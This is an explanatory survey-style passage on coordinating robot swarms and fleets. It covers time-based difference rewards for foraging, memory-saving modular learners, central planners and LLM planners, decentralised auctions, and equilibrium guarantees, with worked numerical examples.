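In *MARS-RA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a large multimodal model, which interprets images as well as text, to judge which of two agents contributed more. Their method merges many such comparisons into a ranking, which it uses to adjust each agent's reward. They argue that relative judgements are more reliable when feedback is noisy or agents join and leave. But something has to observe the agents to compare them, and a foraging robot with a few kilobytes of memory couldn't run such a model itself.

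### From pucks to seconds

A foraging robot in the field cannot measure either term of the difference reward, so Kaminka derives a version that uses time instead of pucks.

Kaminka divides each robot's work into stages. A stage begins with a conflict, meaning an impending collision, and lasts until the next one. It consists of the time the robot spends resolving the conflict, *C*, and the time it then works undisturbed, *P*. He assumes that the swarm gains *b* for each second of work and loses *a* for each second of conflict. The collective reward for a stage is then the sum of *bP* − *aC* over all the robots. Over a whole mission, he divides the total reward by the time elapsed rather than by the number of stages, because otherwise a two-second stage would count as much as a two-minute one.

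A robot's selfish reward is its own part of that sum, bP − aC. Like the drivers' rewards in the traffic example, these rewards add up to the collective reward but are not aligned with it.

To get the difference reward, Kaminka has to estimate what the other robots would have earned if this one had not been there. Kaminka rejects the easiest assumption, that they would have earned the same, because robots take up space and so affect one another. Under that assumption, the other robots' terms would cancel and the difference reward would again be the selfish reward.

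He then considers two extreme assumptions about the robot's effect. If the conflict ended only because the robot was present, then without it the others would have spent the whole stage in conflict, and each would have earned −a(P + C). If the robot was the sole cause of the conflict, then without it the others would have worked for the whole stage, and each would have earned b(P + C). Kaminka adopts the second assumption because it has worked best in experiments. His article uses both of its labels, "disruptor" and "benefactor", for this assumption in different places, so the equation is a safer guide than the name. He also sets the absent robot's own contribution to zero.

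Subtracting what each of the other robots would have earned from what it did earn gives

(bP − aC) − (bP + bC) = −(a + b)C

and the difference reward for the robot is therefore

bP − aC − (a + b) × (the total conflict time of the other robots)

The factor is a + b because, for each second in conflict, another robot loses a and also misses the b it would have gained by working. If no other robots are around, the last part of the formula is zero, so the same formula gives the robot its selfish reward.

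This reward meets the condition for alignment as long as the robot's action doesn't affect the length of the stage, because Kaminka then subtracts a fixed amount, b times the length of the stage for each other robot. If the action does affect the length, the reward for a single stage may mislead. The average reward per second is still aligned, because Kaminka subtracts b per second for each other robot whatever the robot does.

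### The doorway in numbers

An invented example illustrates the three rewards. Three robots meet at the nest entrance, the stage lasts 20 seconds, and a and b are both 1. One robot, on its way in, can push forward or back off. If it pushes forward, it gets through in 4 seconds, but the other two need 12 seconds each to untangle themselves. If it backs off, it loses 8 seconds and the others lose only 3 each.

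| | Push in | Back off |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's own conflict time and working time | 4 and 16 seconds | 8 and 12 seconds |
| Conflict time of each of the others | 12 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Selfish reward | 16 − 4 = 12 | 12 − 8 = 4 |
| Collective reward | 12 − 4 − 4 = 4 | 4 + 14 + 14 = 32 |
| Difference reward | 12 − 2 × (12 + 12) = −36 | 4 − 2 × (3 + 3) = −8 |

Pushing scores 8 points higher than backing off under the selfish reward, but 28 points lower under both the collective reward and the difference reward. The difference reward is negative for both actions, but this doesn't affect the robot's choice, because the robot only compares the two values.

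Kaminka's choice between the two extremes doesn't affect the decision here either. If he had assumed that the other robots would be stuck for the whole stage without this one, its difference reward would have been 44 for pushing and 72 for backing off, again a gap of 28. The assumption matters once the robot has to estimate the other robots' delays.

### What the robot can measure

No robot in a swarm can read its neighbours' clocks, so the robot at the doorway can't calculate −36 or −8. Kaminka gets round this with three approximations. He assumes that a and b are the same for all robots, counts only the robots that this one can sense, and estimates the conflict time of each from the robot's own. The reward becomes

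bP − aC − (number of neighbours) × (a + b) × (the robot's own conflict time)

Worryingly, when this is applied to the doorway, pushing still scores higher than backing off, and by a wider margin than under the selfish reward. This result is not in Kaminka's article. If the robot pushes, it is delayed by 4 seconds, so it assumes that the others lost 4 seconds each and scores 12 − 2 × 2 × 4 = −4. If it backs off, it assumes that they lost 8 seconds each and scores 4 − 2 × 2 × 8 = −28.

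Kaminka describes the estimate as the robot's average conflict time over earlier stages, but using this average doesn't solve the problem. If the average is 6 seconds, the deduction is 24 whatever the robot does, and pushing still gets the higher reward, −12 compared with −20. The approximate reward ranks the actions in the same order as the selfish reward whenever the stage has a fixed length and the number of neighbours is the same for both actions.

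The approximation helps only if a robot's own delay roughly indicates the delay it causes others. This is plausible when two robots meet head-on in the open, since neither can pass until one turns, which soon frees both. At the doorway, however, a robot's own delay falls as the delay it causes others rises.

The approximate reward can also differ from the selfish one over a series of conflicts. It penalizes a second of conflict more heavily among five robots than between two, so a robot may learn to avoid actions that lead it into crowds. If pushing in causes a jam that delays the same robot on its way out, it may learn from that too. Whether these effects outweigh the immediate gain from pushing in depends on the layout and traffic, and must be tested by experiment.

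Kaminka acknowledges that using the average of a robot's own past delays as an estimate for the other robots has no formal basis. Experiments with the minimum or maximum instead were largely inconclusive.

### Fifteen years of experiments

Kaminka's group has tested versions of this idea for about 15 years. In the experiments, Sony's AIBO robot dogs collected cans, and small cylindrical Krembot robots searched for objects. The group also simulated foraging, searching and warehouse work. The robots didn't communicate with their neighbours. They learned only how to respond to an impending collision, and a fixed program handled the rest of the task. In most studies, a robot learned to pick one of several ready-made collision-avoidance methods rather than learning individual movements. The method it picked controlled the robot until the conflict was resolved.

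According to Kaminka, swarms that learned in this way consistently outperformed swarms with hand-tuned collision avoidance. The early versions ignored a robot's effect on others, and later versions that approximated the difference reward did better. This suggests that alignment helps, though the versions also differed in other ways. Rewards based on time worked as well as aligned rewards based on items, and sometimes better. Kaminka thinks this is because time is a finer measure. A robot may go through many conflicts between one puck and the next, and each conflict gives it a new pair of times to learn from.

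In the great majority of experiments, physically identical robots divided into groups, each with its own way of dealing with collisions. This might help because a mixture of responses can do better than a uniform one. At a doorway, for example, the robots jam if they all push, and none get in if they all back off. Nobody assigned the roles, and Kaminka notes that his model can't predict whether a swarm will diversify or how much.

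In this model's terms, the foragers that learned to wander without achieving anything had a true b close to zero but were still rewarded for every undisturbed second. Making the reward better aligned, as the difference formula defines alignment, would not have helped, because the collective reward in that formula is also measured in time. The designers have to check separately that more working time still means more pucks.

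The proxy has other limits. Two ways of avoiding a collision may take the same time but use different amounts of energy, and the reward doesn't distinguish them. Real robots sometimes can't tell a wall from another robot, so they may record a conflict when there was none. The model also covers only tasks in which robots coordinate to keep out of each other's way. Two robots carrying a long table together have to coordinate while they work, so the time they spend coordinating is not entirely wasted.

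### The missing proof

Kaminka knows of no proof that robots which each learn from their own difference reward will reach the best behaviour for the collective, and he calls this perhaps the most urgent open question about the model. Alignment ensures that one robot's improvement also improves the swarm if the other robots don't change their behaviour, but they do change it while they are learning. An action that used to earn a robot a high reward may therefore stop doing so because its neighbours respond differently. If there are several equilibria, the swarm may also settle in a poor one.

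A second gap is that even a proof for the exact difference reward would not cover robots that approximate it by estimating their neighbours' delays from their own. Nobody has yet worked out how large the resulting errors can be. Kaminka's two extreme assumptions about a robot's absence give upper and lower bounds on the true value, and he suggests starting from those bounds. The derivation also assumes that every robot in the swarm takes part in every conflict, whereas real collisions involve only a few.

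For now, the case for using the method on actual robots is empirical. Kaminka reports that swarms seem to reach high collective rewards across a wide variety of environments, even with very simple learning algorithms. This evidence is much more useful to engineers whose tasks resemble one of those environments.

### Learning with very little memory

A robot at a doorway should respond differently to a neighbour on its left than to one on its right, so it has to tell such situations apart. An ordinary learning algorithm does this by storing a separate estimate for each situation. If the robot is at the centre of a five-by-five grid and notes only whether each of the 24 surrounding cells is occupied, there are 2^24, or 16,777,216, possible situations. At one byte per estimate, storing them all would take about 85 times the memory of the best-equipped robot on Shtossel and Kaminka's list.

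Shtossel and Kaminka split the problem by giving each cell its own learner. Each learner only has to distinguish "occupied" from "clear", so the 24 learners store 48 situations in total. When the robot risks a collision, every learner recommends a direction of travel. A fixed procedure that the researchers call the council then combines the recommendations into probabilities and draws one direction at random. Afterward, the robot measures its reward and passes the same number to all the learners.

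The experiments represented the robots' surroundings more coarsely. Simulated Krembots, 6.5 centimetres across, had eight range sensors, which gave 256 possible situations for an ordinary learner and 16 for the modular one. Groups of 4 to 36 robots foraged in an arena of 1.5 square metres, where a new puck appeared whenever a robot picked one up. The robots learned for 12 simulated hours, then foraged for 20 minutes with learning switched off. Shtossel and Kaminka scored each swarm by the number of pucks it collected in those 20 minutes and repeated each test with 20 different starting arrangements.

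| Home base | Scores of the modular learner compared with the alternatives |
|---|---|
| In the middle | All methods about equal with up to 12 robots; at 28, level with a fixed avoidance rule and behind the best ordinary learner |
| Near a corner | Close to the fixed rule; ahead of the ordinary learner in thin traffic, but falling as the arena filled up |
| Two bases, near opposite corners | Always ahead of random moves, but behind the fixed rule |

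The fixed rule in these comparisons, Dynamic Window, steers a robot towards the free space closest to its current heading and does not learn. The modular learner's achievement is saving memory, since it never clearly beat this rule at foraging. The ordinary learner was not always best either, and it collected less than robots that moved at random when the base was near a corner and there were few robots. Shtossel and Kaminka suspect that the modular learner struggled with two bases because a robot then had to respond to the same sensor readings with different moves, depending on where it was heading.

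The study also casts doubt on an explanation Kaminka had offered a year earlier. He believed his earlier swarms had succeeded largely because the robots could choose among complete collision-avoidance methods. But when Shtossel and Kaminka let the ordinary learner choose among eight plain directions, it collected more pucks than when it chose among three complete methods.

In one test, replacing the approximate difference reward with the selfish reward made the ordinary learner perform much worse. The approximation therefore gave that learner something the selfish reward lacked, even though the two rank actions identically in a simple case like the doorway. In the simulation, unlike in the doorway case, stages varied in length and conflicts varied in the number of robots involved.

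The modular learner did equally well with the selfish reward and the aligned one. Shtossel and Kaminka present this as robustness and say they can't yet explain it. But it also means that the only learner in the study small enough for these robots gained nothing from an aligned reward. One possible reason is that the eight learners inside each robot all receive the same reward, however much each one's advice contributed to the move. Like a team reward, this shared reward is noisy, and the noise might hide the difference between a selfish reward and an aligned one. Giving each internal learner its own difference reward would be one way to test this.

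## Central command

Under central command, one planner sets each robot's task, and often its route and timing. The robots don't need their own rewards, so nobody has to align those rewards with the collective objective.

A broadcast goal also comes from a single source, but it leaves the decisions to the robots. If they all receive a radio message to clear the doorway, each robot still has to work out whether it should move. A temporary leader gives orders to particular robots, but it is a member of the group, and another robot can take over its role. A human operator may set only the mission and leave the planning to the robot. Engadget's *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous* describes a robot that takes a job from a worker in ordinary language and works out the priority, route and timing for itself. Amazon is piloting the robot in its labs and plans to use it in Europe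 in the first half of 2027.

### The case for one planner

The argument for central command rests on four premises: the planner knows the state of the robots and their surroundings, it can compute a good plan before that state changes, its orders reach every robot, and the robots obey. If all four hold and the plan is the best possible, the group can't do worse than if the robots decided for themselves, because the planner could always order them to do what they would have done anyway. It can also order two robots in a corridor to switch to the smoother side together, which neither would gain from doing alone. The dispute is therefore about how often the premises hold.

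A central planner can track the state of its robots most easily on a mapped floor. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, represents a warehouse as a network of marked locations, and a robot's state as its position, heading, goal and whether it is carrying anything. Elsewhere, robots often have information that the planner lacks. In *Multi-Robot Task Planning for Multi-Object Retrieval Tasks with Distributed On-Site Knowledge* (2025), each robot learns how likely various objects are to be in the rooms of its own area, and a central language model uses these probabilities to assign the searches. This gives the planner better information, but that information includes any mistakes the robots have made.

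Reaching every robot is harder outside a building with its own radio network. *DynaHMRC* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disaster site where robots have little bandwidth and an intermittent link to a central computer. Designers have to decide in advance what a robot will do when it receives no orders, even if it only stops.

Robots can fail to follow commands exactly even when their goals don't conflict with the collective's. In one laboratory experiment, robots programmed to stop 20 centimetres from a neighbour stopped at about 16 because of a communication lag. Their speeds also varied. A planner can allow for such errors by leaving wider gaps and replanning often, but wider gaps waste space, and frequent replanning leaves less time to compute each plan.

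### Three robots and three shelves

Suppose that three robots each have to fetch one of three shelves, and the planner knows how many seconds each trip would take.

| | Shelf 1 | Shelf 2 | Shelf 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Robot B | 30 | 70 | 80 |
| Robot C | 50 | 50 | 70 |

A quick method is to pick the shortest trip first. This sends A to shelf 1 and then C to shelf 2, which leaves B with an 80-second trip and makes the total 150 seconds.

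The Hungarian method, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the assignment with the lowest total. Every possible assignment uses exactly one number from each row and one from each column, so subtracting the same amount from a whole row or column changes every assignment's total equally and does not affect which one is lowest.

The planner first subtracts each row's smallest number from that row, which is 20 for A, 30 for B and 50 for C. It then subtracts 20 from the column for shelf 3. Every row and column now contains a zero, but A and B both have their only zero at shelf 1. To separate them, the planner subtracts another 10 from both rows and adds 10 to the column for shelf 1, so that no number becomes negative.

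| | Shelf 1 | Shelf 2 | Shelf 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Robot B | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Robot C | 10 | 0 | 0 |

B has to take shelf 1, so A takes shelf 2 and C takes shelf 3. All three entries are zero and the table has no negative numbers, so no other assignment can have a lower total. In the original table, the trips add up to 30 + 30 + 70 = 130 seconds. Robot A travels 10 seconds longer than it would to its nearest shelf, shelf 1, which it would have chosen if it were rewarded for its own short trips.

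The planner minimised only the quantity that somebody chose, which was total travel time. If work can't start until all three robots have arrived, the longest trip matters more than the total. Sending A to shelf 3, B to shelf 1 and C to shelf 2 is then better, because the last robot arrives after 60 seconds instead of 70, although the total rises to 140 seconds.

Three robots can be assigned to three tasks in six ways, but ten robots can be assigned to ten tasks in 3,628,800 ways, and twenty to twenty in more than 2 × 10^18, far too many to check one by one. The computation needed by standard versions of the Hungarian method grows roughly with the cube of the number of robots, so doubling the fleet requires about eight times as much, which is manageable even for large fleets.

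### Routes on a crowded floor

The table is accurate only if a robot's travel time doesn't depend on where the others go. In a busy warehouse it does, so the planner also has to coordinate the routes. On a floor of 100 cells, one robot has 100 possible positions, three robots have 970,200 joint positions and ten have about 6 × 10^19. Finding the fastest set of routes is NP-hard, which means that for every known method that solves all cases, the computing time can grow explosively as the problem gets larger.

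Practical planners settle for good routes rather than the best ones. One simple method, Cooperative A*, plans for one robot at a time. The first robot gets its shortest path, and the planner records which cell it will occupy at each moment. Each later robot's path has to avoid the cells that earlier robots will occupy at the same moment. This is much quicker than searching all the combinations of routes, but a robot early in the order may take a route that forces long detours on the rest.

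Liu, Werfel and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-enabled goal attainment in crowded collectives*, compared this planner with robots that had no plan. Each simulated robot travelled to a random point on a square floor and then received a new destination. The unplanned robots headed for their goals and stopped when they sensed a neighbour within a 120-degree cone in front. Without randomness in their headings, they stayed stuck in small clusters. Random turns got them out of jams but lengthened their journeys. If the turns have a standard deviation of σ radians and the steps are small, the path becomes about e^(σ²/2) times as long, so a σ of 0.75 adds roughly a third.

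Robots that headed straight for their goals and turned at random only when blocked reached about twice as many goals as robots that wandered all the time. On fairly empty floors, they nearly matched the central planner, which had full information. On crowded floors the planner did better, and the best rate for robots without the planner was only about 30% of the planner's best. But they reached 80 times as many goals per second of computing time as the planner did at its most efficient.

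Which figure matters more depends on what is scarce. A company that has already paid for a building and thousands of robots would buy more computers to triple its deliveries, but a swarm whose robots each have a few kilobytes of memory can't add computing power that way. Cooperative A* doesn't guarantee the best routes, so a better planner might widen the gap in deliveries. But Liu and colleagues tested only the constantly wandering robots on real hardware, so their results don't show how much of the planner's lead would remain if robots arrived late.

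### Fleets at work in 2026

Warehouses come closest to meeting all four premises, and the largest robot fleet works in them. In mid-2025, Amazon announced that it had deployed its one-millionth robot, in a network of more than 300 sites. Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (October 2026) still put the fleet at over a million. No single planner directs them all, since each warehouse floor has to coordinate its own robots. A million robots across 300 sites would average about 3,300 per site, including machines that don't drive around.

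A central coordinator on each floor issues the tasks, such as fetching a shelf and taking it to a workstation. Amazon has also developed DeepFleet, a set of AI models trained on the movements of its robots, and says that it shortens the fleet's travel time by 10%. Amazon didn't explain in its announcement how it measured this, and Digital Commerce 360 (2025) called the figure an estimate. Even if the figure is right, it compares two ways of running a centrally directed fleet, so it isn't evidence that central command beats the alternatives.

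The technical paper on DeepFleet reports how well the models predict traffic, and lists rerouting and rescheduling as intended uses. Amazon's researchers had four models each predict a minute of movement on seven warehouse floors left out of the training data. The best model's predicted paths were nearly 9 metres from the real ones on average, but its estimate of the share of time lost to congestion was off by only 3.4%. The second result is probably more useful for managing traffic. The best model used only data on each robot's surroundings, including its 30 nearest neighbours, and did better overall than two much larger models that used data on the whole floor. A central computer may therefore be able to predict congestion without considering every robot at once.

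A version of the alignment problem also arises with Amazon's planners. *Model-Free Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Efficient Multi-Robot Warehouse Operations* (2026), also from Amazon Robotics, deals with shelves that obstruct other shelves. Robots can carry the obstructing shelves away, which may clog the travel lanes later, or shuffle them within the storage block, which keeps the lanes clear but takes longer. The planner chooses the option with the lowest score under a formula, while the company cares about throughput, the rate at which goods get through the warehouse. The best settings for the formula depend on the layout, the number of robots and how densely the shelves are packed, and they shift with demand. Even when robots have no individual rewards, someone still has to find a formula that serves the collective objective.

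Drones can work under central command too. In a typical light show, a designer computes all the flight paths before take-off, and each drone follows its own. When an operator sends drones to search a valley and they divide it among themselves, the operator is in charge of the mission, but there is no central planner. If a drone drops out, the remaining search drones can divide its area between them, whereas drones following fixed paths leave a gap unless someone sends them new paths.

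### Language models as planners

A planner like the one in the shelf example needs somebody to prepare a list of tasks and a table of costs, but a language model can work from a request in ordinary words. *RobotFleet* (2025), an open-source system for central planning, turns a goal into tasks, allocates them to robots, and then has the robots carry them out.

Language models are less dependable at the allocation itself. *FLEET* (2025) lists coordination errors, steps in the wrong order and poor recovery from partial failure as persistent weaknesses when a model generates the whole plan. FLEET therefore has the model produce a graph of the tasks and a table of how well each robot suits each task. A conventional scheduler then looks for the plan that finishes soonest, and an auction among the robots is the fallback when time is short. The survey *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems*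 (2025) finds that the most successful systems for moving in formation divide the work similarly. The language model writes a program or a set of positions once, and fast conventional controllers do the rest.

Researchers disagree about whether one model should plan for the whole team or each robot should have its own. A central model has to read about every robot, and Yu and colleagues argue that it gets worse at picking out what matters as the text gets longer. *COHERENT* (2024), which describes a central planner, raises the same objection to robots that negotiate with each other, because their prompts grow with every added robot and every round of conversation.

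Chen, Arkin and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models*, compared a central planner, a decentralised arrangement and two hybrids on four simulated tasks. One hybrid had the highest success rate on all four and coped best with more robots. Later papers, including COHERENT and *Leveraging Adaptive Group Negotiation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (2026), cite the study as evidence for central planning over dialogue. That is consistent with the hybrid's success if the central planner beat the decentralised arrangement. But the result is three years old, and *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks* (2026) points out that the quality of central coordination depends entirely on how capable the central model is.

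*Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning* (Khatana, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent test with two vehicles in a driving simulator. Each vehicle had to visit 2, 5 or 9 points and return to its start without coming within 7 metres of the other. Either one language model planned both routes, or each vehicle had its own model and a shared program checked the two routes. If the routes came too close, the program sent the place and time of the conflict to one of the models, which planned again. The single model was quicker when there were few points to visit, but the gap narrowed as the number grew. The comparison slightly favours the separate models, because Khatana and colleagues averaged the planning time over the two instead of adding it up. The test also used too few vehicles to show how either method would work with a fleet.

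Yu and colleagues' results support using one model per robot. They tested mixed teams on three kinds of task while the goal, the team, the permitted actions or the no-go areas changed during the work. Their system succeeded more often, and with fewer actions and messages, than the systems they compared it with. However, its robots elect a leader, which proposes how to divide the work. Khatana and colleagues' separate planners likewise relied on a shared checker. Both "decentralised" systems therefore have a central component, and the results provide little evidence about robots without one.

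### A brain that other robots can replace

A group of robots can also make one of its members the central planner. The swarm that requested new code from a language model during its mission had a temporary "brain" of this kind. *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (Zhu, Oguz and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a hierarchy forms. Every robot starts as the brain of a group of one. When two groups meet, one can accept recruitment by the other, and the recruited group's brain gives up the role. Robots then communicate only with those directly above and below them in the hierarchy, passing sensor data up and instructions down. A robot may briefly depart from its instructions to get round a small obstacle. If the brain fails, the nearest robot takes its place and continues with the same formation and goals.

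Zhu and colleagues tested this on up to 12 real robots, a mixture of e-pucks and small quadrotors, without an outside positioning system. The robots formed a hierarchy from scattered starting points, crossed a field of obstacles, moved through a narrowing passage, chose the wider of two openings and searched for missing members. They completed the missions in all trials, though each version had only about five trials with real robots.

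In simulation, groups of up to 125 robots always formed a hierarchy within the time limit. About 5% of trials with 125 to 220 robots ran out of time, as did about 20% of trials with 220 to 250. The number of bytes each robot sent and received almost levelled off once a group had 50 members, because no robot had to communicate with the whole group. This is an advantage over a planner that communicates with every robot directly.

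The hierarchy also held up well when robots failed. In groups of 65 simulated robots, each robot, including the brain, had a one-in-three or two-in-three chance of failing. The surviving robots that could still move reorganised themselves in every trial. When the whole group lost its vision or radio for 30 seconds, it never left more than three robots behind. The real robots were more vulnerable in one respect, because when a quadrotor failed, some of the ground robots below it in the hierarchy lost contact with the group.

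All of these brains failed by stopping. If a brain instead kept working but gave bad orders, replacing it might not help, because its successor continues with the same goals, including any mistaken ones.

### When the planner is wrong

Central command is risky because a single mistaken or compromised planner can misdirect every robot at once. If the planner wrongly marks the work as finished, the whole fleet stops. The jam of delivery robots in Chicago may have been a small example, since the company blamed new routes sent to several robots at the same time.

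Defenders of central command can reply that a single planner is easier to inspect and to stop. This is convincing for the shelf assignment, where anyone can confirm from the table of zeros that no better plan exists. It is less convincing for a language model, whose reasons are hard to check even when its plan is easy to check. A program like Khatana and colleagues' checker can reject routes that come too close together, but it would approve a plan that sent every shelf to the wrong station if the routes were safe.

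Stopping the planner does not necessarily stop the robots, so they need a safe default for when orders cease. This is simple for a shelf carrier and harder for a drone in the air. An intruder who controls the planner may also be able to block its stop command, so the stop signal needs a separate channel.

Robots that make their own decisions can still all make the same mistake. If they run copies of one controller, they share its flaws, and an engineer has to correct every copy. The objection that central command spreads mistakes is strongest when the fault is in the planner alone, for example when it has false data about the floor or an intruder has hacked the central computer.

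The harm from a fault depends on how long it lasts as well as how many robots it affects. A planner that misdirects 1,000 robots for ten minutes wastes 10,000 robot-minutes, and a single faulty robot that nobody notices for a week wastes about the same. In a warehouse, where staff watch the output and a pause does little damage, being able to find and stop a fault quickly is a good reason to accept the risk of a single planner. It is a much weaker reason for drones flying close together, because they could collide before anyone could intervene.

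## Distributed computation

In distributed computation, the robots divide the work among themselves, but the designer has already set the collective objective. For example, robots watching a set of sites may work out locally which robot takes which site, but they don't decide whether to watch the sites or how important each site is.

In *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018) divide the designer's remaining job into choosing the reward that each robot tries to maximise and choosing the procedure by which the robots adjust their choices until none gains by changing again. They also claim that rewards that don't reproduce the collective objective can give a group a better guarantee than rewards that do. This seems to contradict the case for aligned rewards, but two small examples below show how it can be true.

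### An auction without an auctioneer

The three robots in the central command example can divide the three shelves among themselves without a planner by bidding for them. Choi, Brunet and How described a suitable method in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (2009). Each robot calculates its own score for each shelf, here 100 minus the travel time in seconds, and bids that score.

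| | Shelf 1 | Shelf 2 | Shelf 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 80 | 70 | 40 |
| Robot B | 70 | 30 | 20 |
| Robot C | 50 | 50 | 30 |

Suppose the robots stand in a line, so that robots A and C can each exchange messages only with robot B. Every robot keeps a list of the highest bid known to it for each shelf and the name of the bidder. In the bidding step of each round, a robot without a shelf bids on the shelf where its own score is highest, among those where its score beats the listed bid. In the consensus step that follows, every robot sends its list to its neighbours and copies any higher bids from theirs. A robot that finds a higher bid for its own shelf gives that shelf up.

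| Round | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C | After the messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bids 80 on shelf 1 | Bids 70 on shelf 1 | Bids 50 on shelf 1 | B and C give up shelf 1 |
| 2 | Keeps shelf 1 | Bids 30 on shelf 2 | Bids 50 on shelf 2 | B gives up shelf 2 |
| 3 | Keeps shelf 1 | Bids 20 on shelf 3 | Keeps shelf 2 | All three lists agree |

Robot C gives up shelf 1 because robot B bid 70, and receives robot A's bid of 80 only a round later. The trips take 150 seconds in total, 20 more than the best assignment and the same as when the planner picked the shortest trip first. Choi, Brunet and How proved that their auction always ends with the assignment this greedy method would make, and that its total score is at least half of the best possible. This guarantee does not cover travel time. Here the total score is 150 out of a possible 170, or 88%.

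For each task, a robot sends one bid and one name, and only to its neighbours. It doesn't have to reveal its position or its scores for shelves it never bid on. With 1,000 tasks and six bytes per entry, the list of bids and names would take up 6 kilobytes, three times the working memory of the most limited research robots. The number of rounds is at most the number of tasks multiplied by the number of steps a message needs to cross the network, which is 3 × 2 = 6 in this example. If the network splits in two, each half may award the same shelf to a different robot, and the robots won't detect the conflict until the halves are back in contact.

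Robots can also bid for several tasks in a row. A robot's score for a later task then depends on where the earlier one leaves it, so a robot that loses an early task has to release the later ones and bid again. The messages need time stamps so that other robots can discard bids that no longer hold. The guarantee of one half also requires that adding a task to a robot's queue never raises its score for another task. Two adjacent shelves can break this condition, because a robot that is fetching one can fetch the other with little extra travel.

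The auction assumes honest bids and accurate lists, which is reasonable when one designer has programmed all the robots and they work properly.

### Taking turns to improve

In best-response updating, robots choose without bidding. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan and Marden, 2018) describes the round-robin version. The robots start from any allocation and take turns. On its turn, each robot switches to the option that gives it the highest reward, given the others' current choices. The process ends when a whole round passes without a change, and the robots are then in a Nash equilibrium.

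A robot needs to know the value of each site it can reach and how many robots have chosen that site, but nothing about sites outside its reach.

Under the difference reward, the process always ends, even though each switch changes which switches would benefit the other robots. Every switch that benefits a robot also raises the collective objective, so the group can never return to an earlier allocation, and there are only finitely many allocations. Game theorists call this a potential game, meaning one in which a single quantity, the potential, rises whenever any robot improves its own reward.

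The potential can differ from the collective objective. If the robots at a site share its value equally, the potential for a site worth *v* with *k* robots is *v* × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*). The third robot to join gains *v*/3, and the potential rises by the same amount. Best-response updating still ends, but each update increases the potential, not necessarily the group's total.

The robots need to take turns moving. Suppose two robots are at a site worth 10 while another site worth 4 stands empty. Under the difference reward, each robot earns 0 where it is and would earn 4 at the empty site. If both move at once, they leave the better site empty, so both have a reason to go back, and they can repeat this forever. They can avoid this by passing a token around or by waiting random lengths of time. Paccagnan and Marden note that the process also settles, with probability 1, when the next robot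 to update is chosen at random.

If each robot picks a single site, *n* robots and *m* sites need at most *n*² × *m* rounds, or 4,000 for 20 robots and 10 sites. The process can be far quicker. Paccagnan and Marden simulated 100,000 data networks, each with 100 stations choosing what to store from up to 1,000 items, and the slowest run took 11 rounds. But that speed depends on the structure of the choices, and Paccagnan and colleagues point out that finding an equilibrium is computationally hard in general.

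A designer who can't wait for an equilibrium can stop after one round. If the robots start with no sites and each chooses once, this is the sequential greedy method. *Effective Policy Learning for Multi-Agent Online Coordination Beyond Submodular Objectives* (2025) gives this method a guarantee of 1/(1 + *c*) of the best value, where *c* measures how far the robots' contributions can overlap. The guarantee is 100% when they never overlap (*c* = 0) and 50% when one robot can make another's work worthless (*c* = 1).

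### Two ways to stop short

As in the bar problem, the price of anarchy is the value of the worst equilibrium divided by the best possible value. For a class of problems, it is the lowest such ratio across all problems in the class. Two examples show how the price of anarchy depends on the reward. In both, a site counts once, however many robots cover it.

In the idle-robot example, site A is worth 10 and site B is worth 9. Robot 1 can reach both, but robot 2 can only go to site A or do nothing. The best total is 19, with robot 1 at site B and robot 2 at site A.

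Suppose the robots use the difference reward, and robot 1 is at site A while robot 2 is idle. Robot 1 earns 10 and would earn only 9 at site B, so it stays. Robot 2 would add nothing by joining robot 1, so it earns zero either way and may stay idle. The total remains 10, which is 53% of the best possible total. Under equal sharing, robot 2 would earn 5 at site A, so it goes there. This reduces robot 1's share to 5, so robot 1 moves to site B to earn 9, and the total rises to 19.

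In the crowded-site example, both robots can reach both sites, and site B is worth 4. Under equal sharing, two robots at site A earn 5 each and neither will leave for 4, so the total stays at 10. Under the difference reward, each earns nothing at site A because the other already covers it, so one moves to site B and the total reaches 14.

| | Difference reward, worst equilibrium | Equal sharing, worst equilibrium | Best possible |
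|---|---|---|---|
| Idle robot (10 and 9) | 10 | 19 | 19 |
| Crowded site (10 and 4) | 14 | 10 | 14 |

An aligned reward therefore doesn't ensure the best result. Equal sharing is misaligned, since a robot that left the crowded site would raise the total by 4 but lower its own reward by 1. Yet this misalignment helps in the idle-robot example, because robot 2 goes to a site where it contributes nothing and thereby pushes robot 1 to the site where robot 1 is needed.

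### How often the worst case happens

If site B in the idle-robot example were worth 10 instead of 9, the bad equilibrium would be worth exactly half of the best total, the lowest ratio possible for a covering problem under the difference reward. Robot 1 would then be indifferent between the two sites, just as robot 2 is indifferent between working and idling. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) proves a similar result for congestion games, in which the cost of using something depends on how many others use it. When such a game reaches the worst possible ratio, every agent is indifferent between its equilibrium action and its action in an optimal allocation. The paper concludes that these cases need fine-tuning and that agents can easily escape them by choosing at random between equally good actions.

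Random tie-breaking helps only if a robot's options are exactly tied. If each trip in the idle-robot example carried a battery penalty of 0.1, robot 2 would have a definite reason to stay idle.

Wesley and Brown (2026), in *Toward Understanding the Value of Anarchy*, looked for bad equilibria in 18,000 random covering problems with 2 to 6 agents and 2 to 9 sites. All the agents used the difference reward. No equilibrium was worth less than 51.5% of the best value, and most were much better. Best-response updating reached 98.5% of the best value on average, and 96% with the worst order of turns. In the 9,647 problems whose equilibria differed in value, it averaged 97.2%, slightly better than the 96.5% average for an equilibrium picked at random.

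These results suggest that the guarantee of one half predicts typical performance poorly. But the problems were small, and many were easy because there were more agents than sites. A real building may have the awkward layout of the idle-robot example in every corridor, a pattern that random problems would rarely reproduce.

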